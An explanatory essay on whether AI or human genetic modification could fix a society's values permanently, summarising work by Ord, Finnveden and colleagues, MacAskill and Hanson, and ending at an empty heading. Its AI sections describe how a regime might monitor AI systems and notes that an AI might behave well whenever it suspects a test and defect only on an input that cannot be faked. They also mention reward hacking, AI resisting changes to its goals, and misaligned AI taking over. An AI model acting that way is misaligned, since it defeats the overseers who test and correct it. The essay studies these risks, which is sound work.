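# Value lock-in through technology: could AI or human genetic modification fix a society's values permanently?

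## What it means to fix a society's values

Value lock-in is the possibility that one set of values becomes fixed in a society, or in humanity as a whole, for a very long time. Values here are what a person, an institution or an AI system considers good or right and acts to bring about. Most writing on the subject comes from people who study humanity's long-term future, and much of it concerns AI. Some of them argue that advanced AI would let a ruling group preserve its values for millions of years. An older worry is what people might do to their descendants by choosing their genes. Sceptics answer that values have always changed and will go on changing.

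Suppose a government wants people to obey its founding doctrine a million years from now. That is about 40,000 human generations, and roughly 200 times as long as people have had writing. The doctrine's wording would be easy to preserve, since people can copy a text. Preserving its meaning would be harder, because somebody would have to decide what the doctrine requires in situations the founders never imagined, and decide as the founders would have. There would also have to be people (or machines) who still want to obey the doctrine and have enough power to stop anyone who does not, at home or abroad.

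Many rulers have probably wanted something like this. *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky's essay on the long-run effects of AI, lists reasons past emperors and dictators could not keep things as they were: they died, new generations replaced old ones, and rival states could always attack.

### Three definitions

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) treats lock-in as part of his theory of existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. For Ord, losing that potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These include extinction and a permanent dystopia, in which civilisation survives but has little or no value. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gave the example of "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and humanity may never escape.

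*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, remains one of the most detailed treatments of the subject. They quote Ord's definition of lock-in, which is that key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change", but decline to use it because "impossible" depends on whose options one has in mind. For example, if somebody creates a being that dislikes a certain change and will never make it, it is unclear whether the change is possible for that being.

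Their own definition is based on probability rather than ability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. The uncertainty is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations similar to ours, and who treats only things like the weather or the exact DNA of future people as random.

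Suppose this observer sees ten families of values, each with a 10% chance of guiding the world's powerful actors in the long run. Then a war ends in a way that gives two of the ten a 49% chance each and leaves the other eight to share the remaining 2%. Lock-in has happened, although either of the two could still prevail. Finnveden and colleagues would call this global value lock-in because the locked-in feature is the values of the powerful. The term means that all powerful actors end up with values from a much smaller range than was open before, and that any of them is very unlikely to adopt values from outside it.

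The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but finds "lock-in" an awkward word for it, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he prefers the broader term in the title. An effect shows persistent path-dependence if it could easily not have happened, we should expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes how good we should expect the future to be. His example is whether the US or China becomes the dominant power after people build aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over time, but which country won could still matter for the rest of history.

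The definitions give different answers when rulers could change a society's values but never will. Suppose the government with the million-year doctrine has won control of the whole world. Its leaders could repeal the doctrine at any time, but neither they nor their successors will ever want to. Read literally, Ord's wording implies that the doctrine is not locked in, because the leaders could change it. (One could reply that change is almost impossible for everybody else, which is the ambiguity that bothers Finnveden and colleagues.) Under the probability definition, the doctrine is locked in, provided that the outcome was uncertain before this government won. MacAskill would also count it as locked in, as long as some other group could easily have won instead, and he regards such cases as central to what people mean by lock-in. He seems right, because it makes little difference to someone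 living under the doctrine 900,000 years later whether the rulers are unable or unwilling to change it.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the probability definition does not distinguish a rash decision to impose one person's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and would still listen to a good argument. The future is predictable in both cases. The definition also applies whether the outcome is good or bad. Karnofsky, who considers lock-in "a scary possibility by default", accepts that some kinds, such as lasting protection of human rights, could be good.

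AI researchers often use "value lock-in" more loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, applies it to values so entrenched that they resist change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how social norms evolve among people who use AI frequently, and warn of value lock-in when the AI's values do not adapt. A doctrine that resisted reform for fifty years might qualify in this sense, but not for Finnveden and colleagues, who require even a temporary global value lock-in to last at least millions of years.

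### What stays the same, and where

The government in the example might preserve its laws, its hold on power, its citizens' personal values, or their traits. A trait is a lasting characteristic of a person, such as conformity or intelligence. It may influence values without being a value itself.

Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) use kindness to illustrate the difference between values and personality traits in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*. Someone with the trait tends to behave kindly, while someone with the value is motivated by kindness as a goal. Kind people usually do care about kindness, and values and traits are similarly heritable. Some psychologists regard values as surface manifestations of basic traits. Some evidence supports this view, since traits predict later values better than values predict later traits.

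Lake and colleagues compared the stability of values and personality traits over time. In 2017 and again in 2019, they asked 2,875 Australian adults to pick the most and least important values from a series of short lists, and 2,424 of these people also filled in a personality questionnaire both times. The more important a value was to people, the more stable it tended to be. Traits were about equally stable whether they were strong or weak, with small dips at the extremes. This is thin evidence about permanence, because two years is a short time, the average participant was about 54, and about 61% of the people who answered the first values survey were missing from the comparison. Those who stayed were more attached to security and to following rules. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that findings about traits will apply to values.

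Values also differ from norms. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, in which values are abstract goals that apply across situations, whereas norms and attitudes refer to specific actions or situations. For example, loyalty to the founder is a value that could outlive the norm against insulting the founder.

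A regime can therefore last while its values change. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last more or less indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. The government with the million-year doctrine might keep its name, flag and constitution while each generation of officials interpreted the constitution a little differently, until the founders would no longer have recognised it. Values can also outlast the institutions that produced them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes institutions and values as reinforcing each other, but cites historical research that traces present differences in values to events whose institutional cause vanished long ago. MacAskill considers the persistence of values, including values that specify how they should be revised, much more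 important than the persistence of any individual or regime.

Shared traits do not guarantee shared values either. Equally conformist people in a monastery and in a revolutionary party can want opposite things, because they conform to the people around them. A government that made every citizen highly conformist to prevent their values from changing could therefore speed up that change. If its leaders changed their minds, a conformist population might well follow them faster than a stubborn one would.

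How long values can last depends partly on where people store them. A brain holds them for a lifetime at most, so people have to teach them to the next generation, who may reject them. Texts can survive for millennia, but they record too little to settle new questions. Finnveden and colleagues observe that nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have thought about moral dilemmas created by new technologies. Genes can persist far longer than any text, but they influence dispositions rather than specify a doctrine. Institutions keep values in their rules, habits and choice of recruits, so they depend on their staff. An AI system is unusual in that people could copy it exactly and then question the copy about cases the founders never considered, though its values might still change as it learns.

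### Some terms from AI and genetics

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden and colleagues' argument does not depend on superintelligence, and they think that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough. With AGI, the government in the example could use machines to do the work of its soldiers, judges and police, who are now people with wishes of their own.

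Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes one way this can fail, called reward hacking, in which the system finds a loophole in the measure of success and maximises the measure without achieving what the designers wanted. An aligned system is not necessarily good, because an AI that enforced a cruel doctrine would still be aligned if its designers intended it to do so.

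Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It is written H² = Var(G)/Var(P), the genetic variance divided by the total variance of the trait. *Open problems in human trait genetics* reports estimates of around 70% for height and 25% for a fluid intelligence score in the white British population, based on the UK Biobank, a large research database. Heritability describes a population, so the figure for height does not mean that genes account for 70% of any one person's height. It can also change, as *From observational to dynamic genetics* stresses. A trait can have low heritability even when genes are essential to it. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* gives the example of fingers, which people grow because of their genes, although much of the variation in their number comes from accidents with machines.

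Breeders use a narrower version, h² = V_A/V_P, which counts only additive genetic variance, roughly the part where the effects of separate variants sum. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, this is the version that helps estimate how a population will respond to selection. Neither version measures how permanent a trait is. If everyone in a society held the same values, the variance in those values (V_P) would be zero and their heritability would be undefined, whatever had caused the agreement.

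A polygenic score is a statistical prediction of a trait, made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Two people with the same score can turn out quite differently.

In this context, embryo selection means using polygenic scores to choose which embryo to implant after in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Parents choose among the combinations of their own genes that arose by chance in those embryos.

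Germline editing means changing DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. In principle it could introduce a variant that neither parent carries.

### Three views and the questions between them

Disputes about value lock-in often mix up whether it is feasible, likely or desirable. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that AGI would make lock-in feasible for a wide variety of values, and only briefly discuss whether anyone would choose it. MacAskill thinks events within present lifetimes are reasonably likely to have persistently path-dependent effects. Someone could accept both claims and still think lock-in would be terrible.

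On the view that AI could lock in values, the million-year government could succeed by having machines preserve and enforce its doctrine. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones.

On the human-design view, the government would instead choose the traits, or even the values, that its citizens are born with. C. S. Lewis had a similar fear in 1943. In a passage reproduced in *C.S. Lewis on value lock-in*, he described humanity's power over nature as a power that some people exercise over others, "with Nature as its instrument".

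Sceptics think neither method would keep values fixed for long. Hanson argues that immortality is not enough to give an AI system stable values, and he doubts that any single power will take over the world in the way the AI view seems to need. But he allows for another route to fixed values, in which nobody takes over and competition gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common. Karnofsky likewise distinguishes between futures in which governments lock in whatever they choose, futures in which competition has predictable results, and a future that stays open.

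Much of the disagreement depends on facts that nobody has yet established. If an AI system's values drift as it learns, the AI view loses its main support, but the human-design view is unaffected. The human-design view depends on how much genes shape what people value, as opposed to their traits, and on whether selection or editing could make anything permanent across a whole population. Both views require that someone gain and keep control, unless values could narrow without anyone planning it, as in Hanson's competition. People who agreed on all of this could still disagree about who may choose future people's traits and whether any values deserve to be permanent.

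## The case that AI could preserve values for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-in*, the Forethought paper that defines lock-in by probability, makes the fullest version of this case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman finished it in October 2022. They argue that if people build AGI, an institution like the million-year government could preserve its values in four steps. It would store a detailed specification of those values, build AI systems that pursue them, keep the systems' goals from drifting, and stop anything outside from destroying the arrangement. They claim that this is feasible for somebody willing to pay for it, but not that it is likely.

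### Storing a mind instead of a text

Suppose one article of the government's doctrine forbids owning land. After 600,000 years, people live in space stations, and someone claims to own a floor. It is unclear from the text whether a floor counts as land. The founders could probably have decided, because they knew why they wrote the article. They may have hated landlords or thought soil was sacred.

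Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing something that can answer questions. One option is whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for copying a human brain into software, which would let the government preserve the founders themselves. But Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to arrive first, so they concentrate on newly designed AI. Before being stored, this AI would spend a long time discussing edge cases with the founders and learning what each article was for. It would also keep a huge amount of data about the founders, so it could later predict what they would have thought about the floor.

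Those predictions could be wrong, but a mistake need not prevent lock-in. If the AI decides that floors are land and the founders would have disagreed, the doctrine changes slightly, but only once, whereas the meaning of a text can change each time a new judge reads it.

The method should work for many values, such as making all major decisions democratically, banning certain weapons, revering a particular religion, or always doing what some group of people would have wanted. It would not work for every value, since some people object to lock-in itself, and some ways of making decisions cannot stay stable for long.

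### Correcting errors

A stored mind is a long string of bits, and hardware occasionally flips a bit by accident. Such errors are very rare today, but they could accumulate over a million years. The basic remedy is redundancy, which means keeping several copies, comparing them regularly and overwriting any that differ from the majority.

Suppose a stored bit has a 1% chance of being corrupted each day, which is much too pessimistic, and that errors in different copies are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are corrupted on the same day. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. With nine copies, the majority is wrong only if at least five are corrupted on the same day.

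| Copies | Chance of failure in one period | Chance of at least one failure in a million periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 29% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | about 1% |

Each extra pair of copies makes failure roughly 30 times rarer, so reliability rises much faster than cost. This reliability depends on regular repairs. If nobody repaired the nine copies for 100 periods, accumulated errors would make the majority wrong about a third of the time.

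The table covers only one bit, and a mind takes far more. If a mind took a trillion bits, the government would need 27 copies of each bit to reduce the chance of losing any of them in a million periods to about 0.2%. In practice it could use far less storage, because hardware is much more reliable than in this example and there are better codes than plain copying. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a theorem about noisy channels implies that anyone storing a long enough message can make the chance of error as small as they like by using a small constant multiple of the original space.

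All of this arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. If one computer holds all nine copies, a meteor that hits it destroys all nine, and earthquakes and fires can destroy copies over a larger area. The government can reduce this risk by keeping copies far apart and replacing any that are lost or damaged. Local disasters are rare and easy to notice, so it should have time to replace them. To destroy every copy, a disaster would have to strike all over the world at once, or somebody would have to destroy them deliberately. Distance gives less protection against a fault that every site shares, such as a bug in the software that compares the copies.

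The government also has to run the stored mind, which takes a vast number of operations. Any of them might go wrong and pass its error to the next, but the mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1952 that errors need not pile up. *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design* (2023) describes his solution, which is to keep the data in an error-correcting code and alternate between computing and correcting. The probability of error then stays below a constant, however long the chain of operations.

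The simplest way to correct errors in a computation is to split it into parts, run each part several times on different hardware, and pass on the most common result. If the original computation takes *w* operations, keeping the error rate constant requires extra hardware in proportion to log *w*, and the corrected version takes a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*. Because logarithms grow slowly, going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles the overhead per operation. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), von Neumann argued for a logarithmic overhead of this kind, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made the argument rigorous.

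The components still have to be fairly reliable. Von Neumann's construction used gates that take a majority vote of three inputs, and *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) gives the highest failure rate it could tolerate as 0.73%, again with independent failures. Gates with the 1% failure rate of the bits above would exceed that limit, but later work with a different type of gate raised it to almost 9%. The data must also be discrete, because a computer can restore a damaged 1 to exactly 1 but has no way to identify the correct value of a continuous quantity that has drifted slightly. Almost all AI already runs on discrete numbers, so this condition seems easy to meet.

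Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent lock-in, accepts the claim about storage and draws a contrast with North Korea, where every new leader has brought some variation despite the regime's efforts. It also says that nobody has explicitly worked on error correction in this context since the 2022 paper.

### An easier kind of alignment

The second step is to staff the government with AI systems built to pursue the stored values. Designers might be able to make these systems more single-minded than any human official, test them in thousands of simulated crises, and perhaps read their thoughts.

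Nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that alignment could be very difficult. But they think lock-in requires only a simpler version of it. One reason is that AI at roughly human level would be enough, so the government would not have to control anything much cleverer than its own experts. It could also take its time. A company in a race has to align systems as capable as its competitors', but a dominant institution (one with uncontested military and economic superiority) could ban competing AI and spend years studying the internals of a single system.

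The AI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly. Founders who distrust their descendants might prefer an AI that shares most of their values and never has to hand over power. A crude calculation shows why, although values can't really be measured in percentages. If each human generation passed on 99.9% of what it valued, only about 37% would be left after 1,000 generations. A single handover to an AI that kept 90% would preserve much more.

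The point about slowness applies to a government that has already won, but one still competing for dominance may have to rely on AI it has not had time to study. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if people deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, they may not get a chance to solve it afterwards. The researchers expect that misaligned AI systems would then end up ruling the world, so a failure to solve alignment would probably not leave humanity's future as open as it is today.

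### Preventing drift

Error correction keeps a file intact, but an AI system that does useful work has to learn, and learning changes it. If designers could separate an AI's goals from the rest of its thinking, for example as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, protecting the formula would be enough to preserve the goals. But human values appear to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and if AGI is similar, new experiences might sometimes shift its values.

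People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Developers could probably build an AI that most of these don't affect, but it would still have to take in new information to govern a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues therefore describe an institution that could stay stable even if the goals of some of its AI systems drifted.

To settle a hard question, such as the ownership of the floor, the government could restart the original AI from storage and ask it to judge. Because this AI has not been running for the past 600,000 years, its values have had no chance to drift. But it also has no information about later developments such as space stations, so somebody has to brief it, and a clever briefing could decide the case. The government could therefore start several copies, present the evidence and arguments to each in a different order, and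 let them debate the answer. If a copy's verdict depends on the order, something has probably gone wrong. Some copies could also advise on how to brief the others.

For everyday work, the government could keep resetting its systems to a state that it has already tested. A robot guarding a border does not need to remember last year. Frequent resets give it less time to stray, and they make testing easier because the testers only have to consider short stretches of experience. (If AI systems can suffer, some of this treatment might be seriously wrong, as the paper acknowledges.)

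Formation Research proposes forced restarts as a way to break a lock-in, because interrupting the AI's control might give others a chance to act. That could work if the interruption were long enough. But if the AI came back with its original goals and its power intact, the restart would have helped the government by erasing any drift in those goals.

Voting is another safeguard. The government could ask many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds to judge a question separately, then follow the majority. This removes random drift, just as keeping nine copies protects a bit, but both methods fail when the copies share an error. Copies of one mind are likely to make the same mistakes, so an argument that persuades one to abandon the doctrine may well persuade them all.

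Supervision is meant to catch such cases. If an AI working as an engineer had to think about a problem for years, other copies of it that had spent much less time on the problem, and so had changed less, would have to approve each new design. They might not know whether a design was the best one available, but they could block anything catastrophic. They could also listen to a summary of the engineer's reasoning and object if it had clearly broken a rule they never wanted broken. But a selective summary can make almost any good decision sound terrible, so the supervisors would need either a strict definition of a fair summary or a very high bar for objecting.

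The supervisors' task becomes easier if one group of judges interprets the doctrine for everyone. The supervisors then only have to check that the engineer can predict roughly what the judges would say, and that it intends to obey them.

They could also test a copy of the engineer in a simulated crisis to see whether it stays loyal. An AI planning to betray the government might behave well whenever it suspected a test. If the testers are at least as capable as the engineer, they should notice any clue that would give the test away. But some inputs are easy to recognise and practically impossible to fake, such as the factors of certain enormous numbers, and an AI could wait for one of these before misbehaving. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the system whenever such an input appears, or using tools that show what it is thinking. They are unsure how well people will be able to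 interpret AGI, but they think a government willing to sacrifice a lot for interpretable systems would more likely than not get them eventually.

Suppose all of this fails, and some argument reliably turns every AI that encounters it against the doctrine. The government could then design weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it from reaching the others. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical research altogether, which could preserve even a doctrine that people would reject if they thought about it carefully. The government could also halt technological progress, so that nobody ever built a space station and the question about the floor never came up. This might be a great sacrifice, since a civilisation that stopped too early could never leave Earth.

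These extreme measures make the argument for feasibility much stronger, but they also narrow its scope. If there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, as moral realism holds, then all institutions that keep thinking about ethics may end up with similar values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim would then be true only of institutions that refuse to investigate certain questions.

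### Preventing disruption

The last step is to survive disasters and enemies. Past regimes have a poor record. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it. New technologies have also changed values, as when farming made people more accepting of hierarchy. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks leadership succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that dictators would have stayed in power only about four years longer on average if they had not aged.

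If Sandberg is right, immortal rulers would not be enough. The government would also have to deal with rebellion and invasion. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it has already become dominant. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumber both people and disloyal AI systems, and watch anyone who might threaten it. Of these threats, they are most uncertain about cyberattacks, because a single hack might cause worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

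Natural disasters look easier to survive. The paper cites Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. If that rate held for a million years, the chance of such a catastrophe would be about 63%. But an AI civilisation should do much better than humans. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions mainly threaten people by filling the sky with dust, which kills crops, but an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. Biological pandemics would not affect machines. Computer viruses are less likely to evolve by accident than biological ones, because evolution depends on copying errors and error correction can remove almost all of those.

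The government would eventually have to leave Earth, which the Sun will make uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years. Distant colonies could not easily consult each other, but each could carry the same stored values and an agreed method for settling any later differences. These arguments cover every opponent except an alien civilisation, which could be stronger than the government when they first met. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which such a meeting is probably billions of years away.

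They are more confident about storing information and preventing disruption, which "seem solid" to them, than about aligning AI and keeping its goals stable. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot prove that they have identified every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, largely because it could choose to stagnate. They think there is at least a 20% chance that a civilisation could remain stable for a trillion years, and consider it more likely than not if one sets aliens aside.

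This ranking seems fair, though the steps are less separate than it suggests. The last step depends on the one before it, because the government's defences consist of AI systems and fail if those systems' goals drift.

### An AGI that enforces a constitution

In MacAskill's shorter version of the argument, a dominant country, company or alliance wants to fix a constitution permanently. It aligns an AGI to understand the constitution and pursue the goal of enforcing it, then gives the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country directly, or the police and military AI systems might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal systems, and consult the AGI whenever the rules are unclear. The dominant power keeps copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves) in several places. It periodically reloads the original to check that later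 versions, which have been learning, still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares this last step to a US Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution means. Someone would have to explain a subject like facial recognition to the ghosts before they could rule on it, so their ruling could again depend on who briefed them.

MacAskill also imagines Stalin copying his own mind, or an AI imitation of it, until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was Stalin. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict, each pursuing its own happiness or, in Stalin's case, power. An AGI whose only goal is to enforce a constitution should not have this problem,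 which makes it the more plausible route to lock-in.

Values could be locked in without a single power ruling the world. A country could lock in its own constitution for as long as it held a stable share of global power. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty by giving all their military and police AI systems the goal of enforcing it. Each would have to verify that the other had done so, which would require much better tools for understanding AI systems than exist now. MacAskill expects some such treaties to appeal to both sides because they could avoid the damage of war, though the treaties need not be permanent.

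The government could also extend its hold on power in stages, without a million-year plan at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, but use those years to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such steps would add up to more than a million years. However, each step has to be safer than the one before. If every step had a 5% chance of failure, the leaders would have about a 42% chance of completing all seventeen. If the risk started at 5% and halved each time, their chance would be about 90%.

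### Whether anyone would do it

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to create an institution whose goals they could not later change. They also think getting powerful groups to agree would be harder than paying for stability, since a world with AGI could be extremely rich.

They do give some reasons to expect attempts. AGI could speed up technology and politics so much that people lived through many upheavals in a single year. Leaders who wanted only to get through their own lifetimes might then build very stable institutions, and extending that stability could take little extra effort. They also argue that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the probability would be about 63% after 1,000 years and almost 100% after 10,000. But the chance could fall towards zero if a society learned to recognise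 and avoid such states, although they would reply that a lasting ability to avoid them is itself a kind of stability.

MacAskill expects that the variance in how good the future could be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He reasons partly that rulers have often tried to entrench their power and ideology, so some will probably try again once they have better tools.

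One such ruler was the pharaoh Akhenaten, whom Finnveden and colleagues mention in a footnote. He suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and gave his buildings names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments.

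## The case that people could be designed to keep the same values

The million-year government used machines because citizens die and their children grow up with slightly different values. But if technology let people choose their children's values, or stopped people from dying, the government might be able to preserve its doctrine through people instead.

MacAskill gives the most general version of this argument in his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, replying to people who think values will go on changing because they always have. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. He argues that values have changed partly because people have always died and have never been able to determine precisely what the next generation would value. He thinks both causes are about to disappear, in which case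 past change would be weak evidence about the future.

MacAskill expects the necessary technologies to arrive within years or decades of AGI, because he thinks AGI would greatly speed up research. So his version of lock-in still depends on AI, even though people would hold the values.

### Choosing what successors want

The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, not because the older ones change their minds. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, moral progress depends on each generation forming its moral views without too much interference from the last, and it could stop once people can design their successors. He expects most of these successors to be AI systems, but thinks sufficiently advanced technology would probably also let parents choose their biological children's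 preferences.

Values could be fixed this way without a dictator. Suppose parents in 1800 had been able to make their own moral views unshakeable in their children. Most of them would have meant well, and many would have passed on the belief that wives should obey their husbands. Their children would then have wanted to do the same with their own children.

MacAskill thinks that citizens of a dictatorship after AGI would more likely approve of their leader than hate him, because somebody would have designed them to. This differs from most fictional dystopias, such as *The Handmaid's Tale*, where much of the population secretly hates the regime. If the government were certain that its citizens would never rebel, it would have no reason to spy on them.

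That condition is hard to meet. If the design failed in one person in a million, a country of 300 million would have about 300 potential rebels, and a government that had given up surveillance would not know who they were. But the rebels would struggle to recruit anyone, since almost everybody they approached would sincerely support the regime.

Each designed generation would also have to design the next. If each generation copied its own preferences, small errors could add up, as they do in ordinary upbringing. People could avoid this by using the original specification each time, much as the government in the AI version reloads its original AI. But each generation would have to want to do this, so the first designers would need to include that desire in the specification.

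### Living indefinitely and rewriting oneself

MacAskill describes death as a natural limit on how long values and power persist. If medicine could stop ageing, the people who held power when AGI arrived might still hold it in the distant future. They would also have a stronger motive to protect the existing order. Even a ruler who cares nothing about what happens after his death has reason to plan for the next thousand years if he expects to live through them.

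Long life alone would probably do less to preserve values than this suggests. Sandberg estimates that ageing does little to shorten dictators' rule, which implies that other things usually end it. If people stopped dying but kept having children, the young would soon outnumber the old. In a population that grew by 1% a year with no deaths, the original members would make up 37% after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. They could preserve their values only by keeping younger people out of power or by choosing what those people valued.

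An immortal ruler might also change his mind. MacAskill's remaining mechanism, which he calls strong self-modification, could prevent this. People can already change their preferences in clumsy ways, such as making new friends, meditating or taking drugs. He expects people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. This would be easiest for digital people, whose minds would be editable code, but advances in neuroscience might make it possible for biological people too.

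A religious zealot could then make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever change his mind. A political extremist might prove her loyalty by making herself unable to stop supporting the party. Under social pressure, ordinary people might give themselves a permanent horror of whatever their community considered unacceptable.

Some preferences would also be self-protecting, meaning that people who had them would want to keep them. MacAskill's example is somebody who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that preference. Even if the technology let this person reverse the change at any time, they would not want to. A smoker who wishes he did not crave cigarettes, by contrast, would delete the craving if he could. People who could edit their preferences for centuries would therefore tend to lose the ones they disliked and keep any self-protecting ones.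 Someone with a 2% chance per decade of adopting a self-protecting preference would have about an 87% chance of adopting one within 1,000 years.

The effect on society depends on who does this. A hermit who makes his faith unshakeable fixes only his own values. MacAskill worries mainly about people who would fix their values and also hold power for an extremely long time.

### A feedback loop within families

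Another version of the argument, which depends on neither immortality nor AGI, comes from an online discussion about whether society should develop germline engineering. One participant imagined a girl called Sally, whose very conservative parents want her to carry on the family's values. They have her genes modified to make her unusually conformist and socially anxious, and raise her with those values. When she grows up, she wants her own children to share the same values, so she has their genes modified and raises them in the same way. After several generations, the family members have almost identical personalities and values.

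Each step of this story needs a premise of its own:

| Step | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| Sally's parents give her genes that are likely to make her conformist | 1. Genes influence conformity strongly enough, and somebody knows which ones to choose |
| A clinic carries out their wishes | 2. Some parents want such a child, and nobody stops them |
| Sally adopts the creed | 3. Conformist children are more likely to accept what their parents teach |
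| She still holds it as an adult | 4. She goes on conforming to her parents' community, and the community keeps its creed |
| She makes the same choices for her children | 5. Her values include passing on both the creed and the conformity |
| Her children resemble her genetically | 6. Her partner has similar genes, or the couple uses selection or editing again |

The first premise depends partly on how heritable personality is, and the participant had assumed a much higher figure than a meta-analysis later suggested. A defender of germline engineering replied that parents can currently barely influence any personality trait. Even if they could greatly raise a child's expected obedience, chance would still make some of these children fairly independent.

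There is some evidence that parents would make similar choices without being told to. In *Optimized Offspring*, the journalist D'Agostino describes how parents responded when China limited most families to one child in 1980. The government never told them which sex to prefer, but so many chose sons that the country now has over 30 million more men than women. However, parents can reliably learn the sex of a fetus, whereas a genetic test could only estimate how likely a child is to conform. Professional norms might also stop most clinics from offering to make children obedient. But D'Agostino says companies already differ in what they will screen for, so what parents can buy depends on the company willing to go furthest.

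The participant worried about genes and upbringing together because each might be reversible on its own. If a child with ordinary genes were taught to hate outsiders, other people might be able to remove her from that environment and change her mind. A child with genes for unusually strong moral disgust who grew up in a tolerant home might disapprove of her own feelings and accept treatment for them. A child with both the genes and the teaching might refuse any change and insist on passing her values on. The participant compared her to an AI that resists changes to its goals and tries to give its successor the same ones.

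The defender answered that technology that can move a trait in one direction can usually move it back about as easily. This is a good reply to the claim that such genes would be physically impossible to remove, but Sally or her children would still have to want to remove them. Her conformity would therefore protect itself in the same way as the preference for obeying a religious teacher, though probably much more weakly.

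The fourth premise looks the most doubtful. If Sally moved to a liberal city, her conformity might make her abandon the creed sooner than a stubborn sister would. Her parents could prevent this by keeping her among believers. But a community that can isolate its children so well may already pass on its creed successfully, in which case the genes would add less.

Marrying outsiders is another way out of the loop. Joseph Henrich, who studies how genes and culture evolve together, told D'Agostino that embryo selection by the wealthy would have no lasting genetic consequences unless they married only each other. The same should apply to a religious group that selects for conformity. If Sally marries an outsider, their children inherit half their genes from someone who wasn't selected. She could select again, but the loop would continue only as long as each generation paid for selection and agreed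 on which traits it wanted. Henrich doubts that the traits people wanted most in the twentieth century, such as IQ, will be the ones they want most in the twenty-first.

The anthropologist Charles Perreault, who is more willing to speak of lasting effects, told D'Agostino that embryo selection links cultural preferences to genetic inheritance unusually tightly, so that "some cultural choices become biologically ratcheted into future generations". This supports part of Sally's story, since her parents' preferences would affect their grandchildren's genes, but it does not show that the grandchildren would share those preferences. Perreault thinks the size of the effect would depend on how many people used the technology and what they selected for.

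The participant who invented Sally later decided that lineages of people with locked-in values were "very unlikely", but gave no written reason. The participant still objected that parents should not have this much control over a child's values, and that a dictatorship or cult might create a generation of impressionable children. Both objections apply even if the loop does not last for centuries. A cult leader could do a great deal of damage with one generation of exceptionally obedient followers.

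### A group that no longer needs the clinic

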